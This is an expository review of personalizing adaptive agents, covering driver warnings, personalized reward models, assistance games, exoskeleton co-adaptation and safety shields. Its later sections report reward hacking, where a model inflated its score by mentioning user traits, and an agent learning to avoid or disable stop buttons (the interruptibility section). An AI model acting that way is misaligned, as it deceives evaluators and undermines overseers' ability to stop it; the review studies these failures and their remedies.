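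Elmalaki measured the collision warning's performance by combining accuracy, the share of moments at which the system was right to warn or stay silent, with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is high only if warnings and danger occur together. The second measure was needed because most moments of driving are safe, so a system that never warned would still score high on accuracy. The system counted as failing to warn when the gap fell below 7 metres. That is a two-second gap at only about 13 km/h, so the score may be a poor guide to performance on fast roads.

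Elmalaki simulated the drivers, citing participant safety and the COVID-19 pandemic. The moderate driver was average in every respect. The aggressive driver braked and accelerated hard, followed closely and reacted fast, and the slow driver did the opposite. The 32 settings combined four evaluation intervals with eight acting intervals, all in multiples of 0.25 seconds. Elmalaki first tried every setting on every driver to find the right one for each, then ran the Governor for 9,000 iterations.

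| Simulated driver | Best setting (evaluate, act) | Governor's final setting | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 27.5 s, 3 s | 20 s, 3.25 s (second best) | 0.95 |
| Aggressive | 27.5 s, 3.25 s | 27.5 s, 3.25 s (best) | 1 |
| Slow | 20 s, 3.25 s | 20 s, 3.25 s (best) | 1 |

Of the 32 settings, the best for the aggressive driver was the worst for the moderate one. Elmalaki takes this as a reason to personalize the intervals. If real drivers differed this much, using a single setting for all of them would be a mistake.

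But the results are odd. The moderate driver's best and worst settings have the same evaluation interval, and their acting intervals differ by only a quarter of a second. It is hard to see what about a driver could make performance so sensitive to that difference, and a quirk of the simulator could produce the same jump. The best evaluation intervals also don't fit the method's rationale. The slow driver, who takes longest to react, did best with the shortest interval, and the aggressive driver, who reacts fastest, did best with the longest, so something other than reaction time must have determined the best settings.

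The Governor did not find the best setting for the moderate driver, but this mattered little because the second best was nearly as good. One possible cause is the Governor's discount factor of 0.1. Moving from an evaluation interval of 20 seconds to one of 27.5 seconds takes three steps, and with that discount factor a gain on the third step counts for a hundredth of its size. When later gains are discounted this heavily, the Governor can settle on a good setting and never cross the worse ones around it to reach a better one.

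To test within-person variability, Elmalaki replaced one simulated driver with another after 10,000 iterations. The Governor moved to settings that suited the new driver, whether the swap was between the moderate and aggressive drivers or between the moderate and slow ones. Its high learning rate of 0.9 helps it adapt to such changes, but with real people it would make the Governor react strongly to one unusual drive.

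Swapping drivers tests how the Governor adapts to an abrupt, lasting change, as when someone lends the car to a friend. It doesn't show how the Governor would adapt to a driver who is tired on some evenings, or to one whose habits shift slowly over a year.

A test with three simulated drivers can show that the algorithm works as intended and that a setting can in principle suit one driver and fail another, but not how often this happens on real roads, because Elmalaki decided how the drivers would differ. Even in the experiment, one fixed setting of 20 and 3.25 seconds was best for the slow driver and nearly best for the moderate one, so the case for a Governor depends mostly on the aggressive driver.

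Learning time would also be a problem outside a simulator. Even if each of the 9,000 iterations lasted only one 20-second evaluation, the Governor would need 50 hours of driving, and it would take longer in practice because the warning agent has to learn during each iteration. In a second application, a simulated smart house, the Governor again reached the best setting for one occupant and the second best for another. Each trial of a setting took five simulated days, so trying all 25 settings once in a real house would take about four months.

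### Inferring a user from a few comparisons

Researchers on language models have tried to avoid these long trials by learning in advance how people tend to differ, so that the agent only has to find out where a new user fits. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each user by a *latent variable* z, a short list of numbers that nobody observes directly and the model has to infer. The reward of an answer then depends on both the answer and the user:

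P(A beats B | z) = exp(r(A, z)) / [ exp(r(A, z)) + exp(r(B, z)) ]

This is the noisy-choice model with a separate reward function for each value of z. One network, the encoder, reads a few of the user's past comparisons and produces a probability distribution q over z. A second network, the reward model, takes an answer and a value of z and produces a score. Poddar and colleagues train both together to maximize

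E[ log P(the user's choice | z) ] − KL( q(z | the user's comparisons) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is higher when the inferred z predicts the user's choices well. The second penalizes the encoder for departing from a standard distribution p(z) shared by all users, so a user whose answers reveal little gets a vague description.

The medical chatbot from the previous section provides a simple example of this inference. Of its users, 60% want a direct answer and 40% prefer one caveat. If everyone picks the answer they like less 10% of the time, a new user who chooses one caveat over a direct answer has an 86% chance of preferring one caveat, up from 40% before the choice. If the user makes the same choice on a second question, the chance rises to 98%.

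The choice of question also matters. Both groups prefer one caveat to many, so asking users to compare those two answers wouldn't show which group they are in. Poddar and colleagues use the model to select the comparisons expected to give the most information about z. In simulated robot tasks, this achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the rewards, so the learned rewards for one user can be far larger than those for another, which disrupts training a single policy for all values of z. The team therefore replaces each reward with the option's Borda count, calculated for that user alone. Because this count doesn't mix people with conflicting tastes, it ranks the options in the same order as the user's inferred rewards.

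The team tested the method on GPT-2 and Llama 2, language models that were already old or modest by 2024 standards. The simpler test had two synthetic users, one who always preferred the more helpful answer and one who always preferred the more honest answer, according to existing scores. A harder test had four synthetic users with different criteria. With GPT-2, a pooled reward model predicted 49.8% of choices correctly for two users and 53.5% for four, while the personal model predicted 74.8% and 61.5%. With Llama 2 and two users, the pooled model predicted 47.2% correctly and the personal model 76.4%. A user would have to answer between two and eight questions from a fixed survey.

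These gains are large, but the researchers had removed the comparisons on which all the users agreed. When two users disagree on every remaining comparison, a pooled model can hardly do better than chance. More reassuringly, a robustness test found that the personal model still beat the pooled one when the researchers reversed a quarter of the new user's answers. It fell to the pooled model's level when they reversed half, because the answers then carried no information.

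*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) later reports that the method's latent variable can stop carrying information about the user, a failure known as posterior collapse. The model then looks personal but is really a pooled model. To detect this, the researchers reverse all of a user's choices to create an imaginary user with the opposite preferences. A working encoder gives the two users clearly different descriptions, and the proposed remedy builds on that contrast.

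### Learning where to start

Another way to learn from little feedback is to give each user a very small personal model and a good starting point. In methods such as LoRe and PReF, which *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses as comparisons, everyone shares a set of base reward functions and each user has personal weights on them. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use the same structure:

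rᵢ(x, y) = w₁·φ₁(x, y) + w₂·φ₂(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, φ₁ and φ₂ are the shared functions, and w₁ and w₂ are user i's weights. Using more than two shared functions brought no noticeable improvement. Scaling both weights up by the same factor doesn't change which answer scores higher, so the personal part of the model is little more than one number.

Cai and colleagues choose the starting weights by *meta-learning*, which means training a model to adapt well. An inner loop adjusts the shared starting weights by one step for each user, using a tenth of that user's training comparisons. An outer loop checks how well the adjusted weights predict the other nine tenths, then changes the starting weights and the base functions so that the same small adjustment would have given better predictions. The outer loop also counts users more heavily when the model predicts their choices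 badly, so that training doesn't neglect people with unusual tastes.

To illustrate the inner step, suppose one base function rewards detail and the other brevity, and both weights start at 0.5. (In practice the functions need not have such clear meanings.) A long answer scores 1 for detail and 0 for brevity, and a short one the reverse, so the model predicts a 50% chance that the user will pick either one. The user picks the short answer. With a step size of 0.4, the weights become 0.3 for detail and 0.7 for brevity, and the model now predicts a 60% chance that the user will prefer the short answer next time.

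Unlike Poddar and colleagues, this team used choices by real people. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, the 1,287 users had about six dialogues each. The personal model predicted 65.3% of choices correctly, against 64.4% for a pooled model and 64.3% for variational preference learning. On a dataset of Reddit post summaries, with 100 training comparisons from each annotator, the personal model predicted 69.6% correctly, against 67.8% for the pooled model.

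Even these modest gains came partly from building on a newer pretrained reward model than most of the rivals used, rather than from personalization. With the older one, the personal model scored 64.9% and 68.8%, half a point and one point better than pooling. The half-point gain, on PRISM, is one more correct prediction in every 200. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% from personalization on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the task and on how much the system knows about each user.

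When Cai and colleagues removed the meta-learned starting point and learned each user's weights independently, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below the pooled model's. With so little feedback, a personal model helped only if it started from what had been learned from other users. The successful version is therefore a form of partial pooling, even though each user has their own reward function.

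Averages can also hide failures. For the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, the personal model was right only about 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some of that is chance, since a short test will make some users look badly served. If the model were 65% accurate for every user, with ten test comparisons each, the worst tenth would still average about 37%. The method also assumes that a user's preferences stay the same while the model adapts.

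### Whether a personal reward model is easier to exploit

The main safety objection is that a chatbot trained on a personal reward model may learn to give answers that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Cai and colleagues warn that personalization can make it worse, since a reward model trained on a small amount of narrow feedback is more likely to contain errors.

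The less data a model has, the more it tends to overrate the answer a chatbot picks. If a chatbot picks the highest-scoring of 100 equally good answers, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a model trained on 6 comparisons will overestimate the winner's score by about ten times as much as one trained on 600.

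*Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, trained a language model to tailor its answers to a description of the user. The model learned to add a short note mentioning the user's traits, which raised its score a lot but barely improved the answer. The project had about 18,000 annotated samples, so scarce data was probably not the only cause. A reward model that wrote a short critique before giving a score was harder to exploit.

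Gârbacea replies that pooled reward models are easier to exploit than personal ones, because averaging inconsistent judgements creates spurious patterns that a chatbot can learn to exploit. The medical example partly supports this, since the pooled model overestimates how many users would choose a caveat over a direct answer, and more data from the same population would not correct the error. Errors from a small personal sample do shrink as the user gives more feedback, but the personal model is most likely to mislead the chatbot when the user is new and has given almost none.

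Designers can limit how wrong a personal model can be. If the model has only two personal weights, a user's few comparisons can distort little. Designers can also have the model estimate its uncertainty. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found that reward models which predict a single score sometimes give nearly the same score to every answer for a particular user, which makes them useless for choosing between answers. This happened up to 13 times as often for users whose training scores varied little. Models that predict a range of scores avoided the problem on all five tasks.

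None of this shows whether personal models are more exploitable than pooled ones. Cai and colleagues measured how well their model predicts choices but did not train a chatbot on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on answers people have already compared but badly wrong about the unusual answers that training produces. For that reason, Cai and colleagues suggest combining personal rewards with a shared safety model that can block an answer however highly the personal model scores it.

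## The case that the person is learning too

Pooled and personal models both treat the person as having a settled way of responding that the agent has to discover. But researchers who build robots and wearable machines often see people get better at using a device, work out what it reacts to and change their behaviour to suit it. Data from the first hour may therefore describe a beginner who has since become an expert. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines *co-adaptation* as a process in which at least two parties change their behaviour or mental models at the same time while working together.

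The drift that co-adaptation produces is often useful, so an agent that suits a beginner perfectly may be a worse design goal than one that helps the beginner improve.

### A game in which only the person knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this view a mathematical form, now often called an *assistance game*. The paper responded to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot watches someone act and infers what reward they are pursuing. That method assumes the person behaves as if nobody were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would slow down, explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is.

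An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ describing what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. Because they share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, so the designer doesn't have to reward either activity separately.

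In one example, a person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. A person acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 1.00, but the robot infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that making one of each is best whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.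 An observer who looked only at the person's own output would call this choice a mistake.

The team also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions. A simulated expert went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A simulated teacher also visited other valuable areas, and the robot learned more on every measure. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed people are moderately reliable. A robot that expects perfect choices predicts the same route for many different goals, so the teacher cannot signal which goal is right.

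Finding the best pair of strategies takes a lot of computation, because the planner must work out what the human would do under every possible θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the human's computed strategy was still to teach, and the robot's was to interpret the behaviour as teaching.

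This theory has two problems when applied to real people. First, the best pair of strategies assumes that both players could agree on a code beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is infeasible, and they left open how two independent learners would arrive at matching strategies. Second, θ never changes, so the person can learn how to teach but not what they want. Later models relax the assumption of a fixed θ, including dynamic-reward decision processes, in which the reward can change as the agent acts.

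### When to lead and when to yield

Nikolaidis and colleagues addressed the coordination problem with a simple model of how people change strategy. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) illustrates the model with a person and a robot turning a table together. Each follows a *mode*, such as turning it clockwise or anticlockwise. If their modes differ, the person may switch to the robot's at the next step, with a probability that depends on the person's *adaptability*. Adaptability ranges from 0 for someone who always insists to 1 for someone who always gives way.

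In the model, the person has a *bounded memory* and judges what the robot is doing from its last few steps, because people rarely have the time or capacity to weigh a whole history. To lead, the robot therefore has to be consistent, because the person can't switch to its direction if that direction keeps changing.

The partner's adaptability is unknown, so the robot keeps a probability distribution over it and updates that distribution after each disagreement. If all values are equally likely at first, the chance that the partner will switch is 1/2. It falls to 1/3 after one refusal and 1/4 after two. If clockwise is worth 10 points, anticlockwise 5, and each step of disagreement costs 1.5, another attempt to lead is worthwhile only while the chance of a switch is above 30%. The robot should therefore try again after one refusal and yield after the second.

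*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports experiments in which people moved objects with a robot, navigated around one, or shared control of one. Teams performed significantly better when the robot used mutual adaptation than when it only adapted to the person, because many participants adopted the robot's strategy. Participants' trust ratings were comparable in the two conditions, which matters because people may stop using a robot that overrides them. *Shared Autonomy in Web-based Human Robot Interaction* (2019) recommends that the robot comply if a person insists on a path, even though its model starts by assuming that everyone is fully adaptable.

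The model assumes that the robot has correctly identified the better strategy. If the robot were wrong, it would lead its most flexible partners into the worse strategy and yield only to the stubborn ones.

### Praise for getting better

People who train an agent with praise and criticism also adjust to it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and +50 (praise). The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green tiles, some an "alright" dog that took a detour, and some a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the same detour.

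People judged the first step of that detour partly by what the dog had done before. Those who had seen the bad dog gave the step an average score of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen the alright dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one. Only the bad-dog group differed significantly from the others.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the *advantage function*:

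A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing with the current policy, and V(s) is the average value of what the agent currently does there. Suppose crossing the green tiles is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +6 for a dog that always crosses and −4 for a dog that always takes the best route. Praise for the best route also fades as the dog improves. If the dog takes the best route half the time and crosses the green tiles otherwise, that route's advantage is 5, and it falls to 1 when the dog takes it nine times in ten.

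The advantage function fits the experiment only roughly. It predicts neutral feedback for a dog whose performance stays alright, but that dog received the lowest average score. Participants may have been punishing it for failing to improve.

An agent that treats praise as a measure of an action's value can unlearn the behaviour its trainer wanted. Suppose a robot's estimate for staying still is 8, built up from bursts of rapid clicks, and its estimate for moving forward is 5. The trainer now thinks the robot has learned to stay still and gives a single click, worth 1, for staying. If the robot moves its estimate halfway towards the new score, the estimate falls to 4.5. This is lower than the estimate for moving forward, so the reward for staying still causes the robot to drive forward. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot with TAMER, a 2008 method that learns to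 predict human feedback.

Their own method, COACH, uses feedback to change the policy directly. Each update is proportional to

f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where f is the feedback, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make the action more likely. Any praise therefore strengthens the action, however faint it is, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage, the method converges to a policy that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a version that also credits earlier actions. The proof relies on the fact that advantages average zero under the agent's own policy, so feedback on later actions doesn't bias the credit given to earlier ones.

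The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, while TAMER failed at the two that combined simpler skills. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the method worked, so the demonstration is weak evidence about ordinary users. A trainer also can't see the policy and has to guess it from the agent's behaviour.

Another approach is to let the agent learn how best to use the feedback. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that chooses between four ways of using a trainer's "right" or "wrong", such as adding it to the reward or letting it influence the next action. The learner favours whichever way has earned the most points so far. This worked with simulated and real trainers in two simple games, but it needs a score that doesn't come from the trainer, which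 a thermostat or a chatbot often lacks.

### How much of the benefit comes from practice

The best measurements of co-adaptation come from exoskeletons, motorized frames that support a person's movements. Engineers can estimate a wearer's energy use from their breathing, and so track whether the person and the device are improving together. From about 2017, research groups used *human-in-the-loop optimization* to tune these devices. An algorithm tries several settings on the wearer, estimates the energy used with each, and searches near the settings that required the least. Early studies found large reductions in energy use but did not establish how much came from the tuning and how much from practice.

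In *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, Poggensee and Collins (2021) separated the two. Fifteen healthy young adults who had never worn an exoskeleton walked on a treadmill with motorized ankle devices. Four settings determined how hard the device pushed and when. On the first day, everyone tried generic values for these settings, averaged from the best values for ten people in a pilot study. The generic values reduced the energy used in walking by 10% compared with wearing the device with its assistance switched off.

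The participants then trained for five days, practising for 72 minutes each day before further tests. One group always practised with the generic setting. The second practised while an optimizer searched for each person's best setting, continuing each day from where it had stopped. For the third group, the optimizer started again from the same point each day.

| Practice with | Saving with generic setting after training | Saving with optimizer's setting |
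|---|---|---|
| Generic setting only | 28% | not tested |
| Optimizer that continued | 31% | 39% |
| Optimizer that restarted daily | 18% | 12% |

Of the 39% saving in the second group, the generic setting provided about 10 percentage points on the first day. Practice added about 21 points, or about half of the saving, and customization added the remaining 9 or so, about a quarter.

Customization may account for less than a quarter of the gain. The pilot participants had only two days with the device, so the generic setting suited people who were not yet fully trained. The optimizer ended with a stronger push that peaked slightly later, and the best peak timing differed between wearers by less than 2% of a stride. Part of the gain may therefore have come from a setting that would suit any trained wearer. The shares are also imprecise because each group had only five people.

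To measure how quickly people learned, Poggensee and Collins fitted a curve to the energy cost of walking with the generic setting:

cost = a + a₀ · e^(−ωt)

Here t is minutes of assisted walking, a is energy use after full adaptation, a₀ is the extra energy use at the start, and ω is the speed of learning. Across all participants, energy use came within 5% of its final level after 109 minutes, longer than most exoskeleton studies last. The group with the continuing optimizer took 131 minutes and the generic group took 218, so moderate variation seems to have helped people learn.

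The device's timing settings stabilized within about 40 minutes of optimization, but the strength of its push was still rising after six hours. According to the fitted curve, it would have taken about 32 hours to level off. Participants at first found even the generic push too strong and later became comfortable with it, so the best setting was changing as they learned. An optimizer that stopped after the first hour would probably have settled on too weak a push.

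Other devices are easier to learn. *Metabolic cost adaptations during training with a soft exosuit* followed people who carried a 20-kilogram load while wearing a device that assisted their hips. The device reduced the energy they used by 6.2% in the first session and 10.5% in the third, after which the reduction levelled off. It was still 10.1% five months after the last session, so the improvement was lasting drift rather than day-to-day noise.

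### Training the controller in simulation

In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reached a result that seems to count against both customization and long practice. They trained a controller for a hip exoskeleton on a simulated body with 208 muscles. One neural network learned to copy recorded movements, a second learned to activate the muscles, and a third learned to provide assistance that reduced muscle effort. The recordings showed one person walking, running and climbing stairs for ten seconds each. During training, the team randomly varied muscle strength and the exoskeleton's physical properties so that the controller would work for different people. Training took eight hours on one graphics processor.

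The team then tested the same controller on real people without tuning it for anyone. Participants used 24.3% less energy walking, 13.1% less running and 15.4% less climbing stairs than they did without an exoskeleton, with eight participants in each test. The controller adjusts its assistance to the angle and speed of each thigh, so different people receive different assistance from one shared policy.

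This is strong evidence that a device can help people without being tuned to each of them, but weaker evidence that practice is unnecessary. Six of the eight people in the walking test had used an exoskeleton before. The smallest saving in the group was 19.9%, so the two who hadn't used one saved at least that much, and prior experience can't explain the whole result. But Luo and colleagues didn't track participants over several days, so nobody knows how much more they would have saved with practice. The results also don't show that simulation does worse than optimization, because the 24% and 39% figures come from different joints and different baselines.

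Luo and colleagues say their controller isn't directly suitable for people with impaired gaits, whose movements differ too much from the recordings. *Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-Stroke Gait Rehabilitation via Simulation-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* proposes a compromise for stroke patients. The agent trains mostly on simulated data, and the designers then retrain only the last part of its network on a few samples from patients. This is a form of partial pooling in which a simulated population provides the shared part.

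### Learning what wearers want while they adapt

Saving energy may not be what a wearer cares about most. Someone might accept a higher energy cost in exchange for better balance or less strain on a sore knee. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, published in September, therefore learn two functions for each user:

settings → outcomes → reward

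The first function predicts how the wearer's body will respond to a setting. The second predicts how much the wearer values those outcomes. The agent learns the second function by asking the wearer whether each new setting is better than the previous one and interpreting the answers with the noisy-choice model. With this split, a change in the wearer's skill affects only the first function. The agent can still use what it has learned about the wearer's priorities, even on another device.

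The method tracks the wearer's progress by giving recent measurements more weight, and it estimates from the data how quickly to discount old ones for each user. Park and Collins tested it on 30 simulated users, whose learning speed they based on the earlier experiment with real wearers. A simulated user completed 95% of the adaptation after 200 trials, or nearly seven hours at two minutes per trial. The learned discount rate was close to the ideal one, and it made late predictions slightly more accurate than weighting all measurements equally.

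The agent also chooses which settings to try, preferring those that should help it most with comparisons that are still difficult for it. It needed 413 trials, or about 14 hours, to predict 90% of a simulated user's choices correctly, compared with 958 when the settings were random. When the two outcomes differed more clearly in value, about 50 trials were enough.

Park and Collins have not yet tested the method on people. In their simulations, users' bodies respond differently over time, but their priorities stay fixed. A real wearer who starts out cautious and later wants to walk fast would change in both ways, and down-weighting old measurements of the body would not correct for the change in priorities.

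### When both sides adjust at once

Two learners can also interfere with each other. Suppose a robot hands parts to a worker, and their hands start 10 centimetres apart. If only the robot adjusts, closing 90% of the gap each time, the gap shrinks to 1 centimetre and then to 1 millimetre. If the worker also closes 90% of the gap at the same time, they overshoot each other. The gap becomes 8 centimetres in the opposite direction, then 6.4 in the original one, and is still about 1 centimetre after ten handovers. In general, if the person closes a fraction p of the gap and the robot a fraction q, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − p − q. If both close the whole gap every time, they swap positions each round and the gap never shrinks.

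This model is far simpler than any real pair, but it shows why slowing one learner down can help. If the worker closes 90% of the gap and the robot only 10%, they meet on the first attempt. The experiment by Poggensee and Collins also suggests this. Their restarting optimizer exposed wearers to widely varying settings throughout the five days, and some participants who had improved early on returned to their starting level. The researchers suggest that these wearers adopted a cautious gait that was tolerable at every setting but didn't work well at any of them. The continuing optimizer also began with large variations but narrowed them as it learned, so wearers could practise with more stable settings. A fixed controller prevents the two learners from continually adjusting to each other, but it never adapts to the wearer's progress.

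A person and an agent can also settle into a stable habit that is bad for the person. *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users reveal complex mechanisms* (Poggensee and Collins, 2024) reports that strong ankle assistance reduced the total energy used in walking but increased activity in muscles around joints that the device did not assist. It recommends long-term study of this effect to prevent overuse injuries. An optimizer that measures only energy would count such a gait as a success. Measuring more outcomes should help. In the 2026 simulations, leaving out an outcome the user cared about did much more harm than including an irrelevant one.

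Studies of people and robots rarely run long enough or measure enough to detect either problem. Of the 20 robot studies Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, only four considered users' experience or learning. Some designers therefore restrict what the device can do while both sides adapt. Luo and colleagues' controller switches off its assistance if the wearer's hip movement is more than 50% outside the range in its training recordings, and the stroke system keeps its assistance within a corridor that clinicians can interpret.

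## The case for fixed limits on what the agent may adapt

An exoskeleton that switches off when a hip moves too far does so for every wearer, including one who has grown used to strong assistance and likes it. Some researchers and developers want more limits of this kind. They think an agent should never learn some things from the individual, whatever feedback that person gives.

One reason to fix limits is that feedback is a poor guide to rare harms. A driver who dislikes early collision warnings can show it on every trip, but may go decades without the crash that the warnings are meant to prevent. An agent that learns only from this driver gets plenty of evidence for warning later and almost none against it. Trial and error is not a safe substitute for feedback. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023)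 notes that an agent without a model of its environment cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a conventional agent trained on a car-racing game spent about 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best performance. Feedback also leaves out people who don't give it, such as the pedestrian in front of the car.

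### A ceiling on cost

The standard way to build a limit into the learning problem is a *constrained decision process*. After each action, the agent receives a cost C as well as a reward R, and the designer sets a ceiling d on the total cost:

maximize E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

E is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ is the discount factor. In a collision-warning system, R could fall each time a warning annoys the driver, and C could count the warnings that come too late.

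A simpler design would subtract a penalty for late warnings from the reward, as the thermostat does for energy use. Suppose an early setting produces ten annoying warnings and 0.1 late ones a month, while a late setting produces two annoying warnings and one late one. If each annoying warning subtracts 1 point and each late warning subtracts 5, the early setting scores −10.5 and the late setting −7, so the agent chooses the late setting. For a driver who minds annoying warnings half as much, the scores are −5.5 and −6, so the agent chooses the early setting, and the more irritable driver gets less protection. A ceiling of 0.2 late warnings a month would prevent the agent from using the late setting all the time for either driver.

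But the ceiling applies to an average, and an agent that maximizes reward will push the average up to the ceiling. It could choose the late setting one month in nine and still average exactly 0.2 late warnings. The same can happen across people: if nine drivers in ten have the early setting and the tenth has the late one, the group averages 0.19 and meets the ceiling, even though the tenth driver gets ten times as many late warnings as each of the others. A ceiling meant to protect individuals therefore has to apply to each person separately.

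Kazantzidis and colleagues point out that constrained methods also assume that someone can write down the reward. But an agent that serves people often has to learn the reward.

### A collision warning with a minimum

A *shield* checks each action before the agent carries it out. Gu and colleagues distinguish three forms. *Action masking* removes unsafe actions from the agent's options, *action replacement* replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, and *action projection* moves an unsafe action to a nearby safe one.

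Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and the warning system has to choose how many seconds before impact to sound the alarm. If the driver takes r seconds to react and then brakes at b metres per second squared, the alarm has to sound at least

r + v / (2b)

seconds before impact, where v is the car's speed. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, that is 2.75 seconds. The designers make this the fixed minimum at that speed, and the agent may tune the timing to the driver only above it.

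The agent might give a driver who is often distracted 4 seconds of warning. Another driver might complain about early alarms until the agent would choose 1.8 seconds, which is below the fixed minimum of 2.75. Masking would exclude 1.8 from the agent's options, replacement might substitute a factory setting of 3.5 seconds, and projection would raise the warning time to 2.75.

This design separates a personal comfort layer from a safety layer that all drivers share. Developers can test the shared layer once for everyone. A mistake in the personal layer can make the alarm annoying but cannot push it below the minimum. The shared safety model that Cai and colleagues suggest for chatbots has the same structure.

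The agent needs a signal when the shield changes its action. If the agent chooses 1.8 seconds, the shield moves the alarm to 2.75, and the agent credits the good result to 1.8, it will learn to treat 1.8 as safe without having tried it. Nobody would notice the error until someone removed the shield or copied the learned values to a car without one.

Health apps can limit the probability of an action instead of ruling single actions in or out. *IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) kept the probability of sending an activity suggestion between 0.1 and 0.8 in simulations based on an earlier walking study. The stated purpose was to keep the agent learning, since an agent that stopped sending suggestions to someone could not detect whether that person had become more receptive. The upper limit also restricts how often the app can pester anyone. Both limits force some wrong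 choices. Over 90 days with five decisions a day, a user whom suggestions never help would still receive about 45 of them, and a user whom they always help would miss about 90.

In a pilot with ten real participants, Tomkins and colleagues also used fixed rules as a mask. The app could not send a suggestion if the person was already active, had been very active in the past two hours or had recently received another message. To send one, it also needed a working connection to the phone and fresh data from the watch. These rules left the agent only about 23% of its decision times, or roughly 100 of a possible 450 per person, which shows that strict rules can make the shortage of personal data much worse.

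### Stops that should not change what the agent values

People are often the last safety layer, because they can press a stop button or take over the controls. If the agent treats these interventions as ordinary outcomes of its actions, it may learn to avoid whatever tends to precede them, or even to disable the button.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and it earns nothing. These shutdowns lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The designers wanted to protect the robot from the rain, but they taught it to avoid its more important job.

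The proposed solution is to treat a stop as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of a feature of its world. The agent then acts according to

π′(a | s) = θ · I(s) · π_stop(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's own policy, π_stop is the policy it follows when stopped, I(s) indicates whether the agent should be stopped in state s, and θ is the probability that it obeys. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated stops, π becomes as good as the best policy for a world without stops.

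Q-learning meets this definition because its update uses the highest entry for the next state, max Q(s′, a′), whatever the agent does there. Sarsa, a similar method, does not, because it uses the entry for the action the agent takes next, which a person may have forced.

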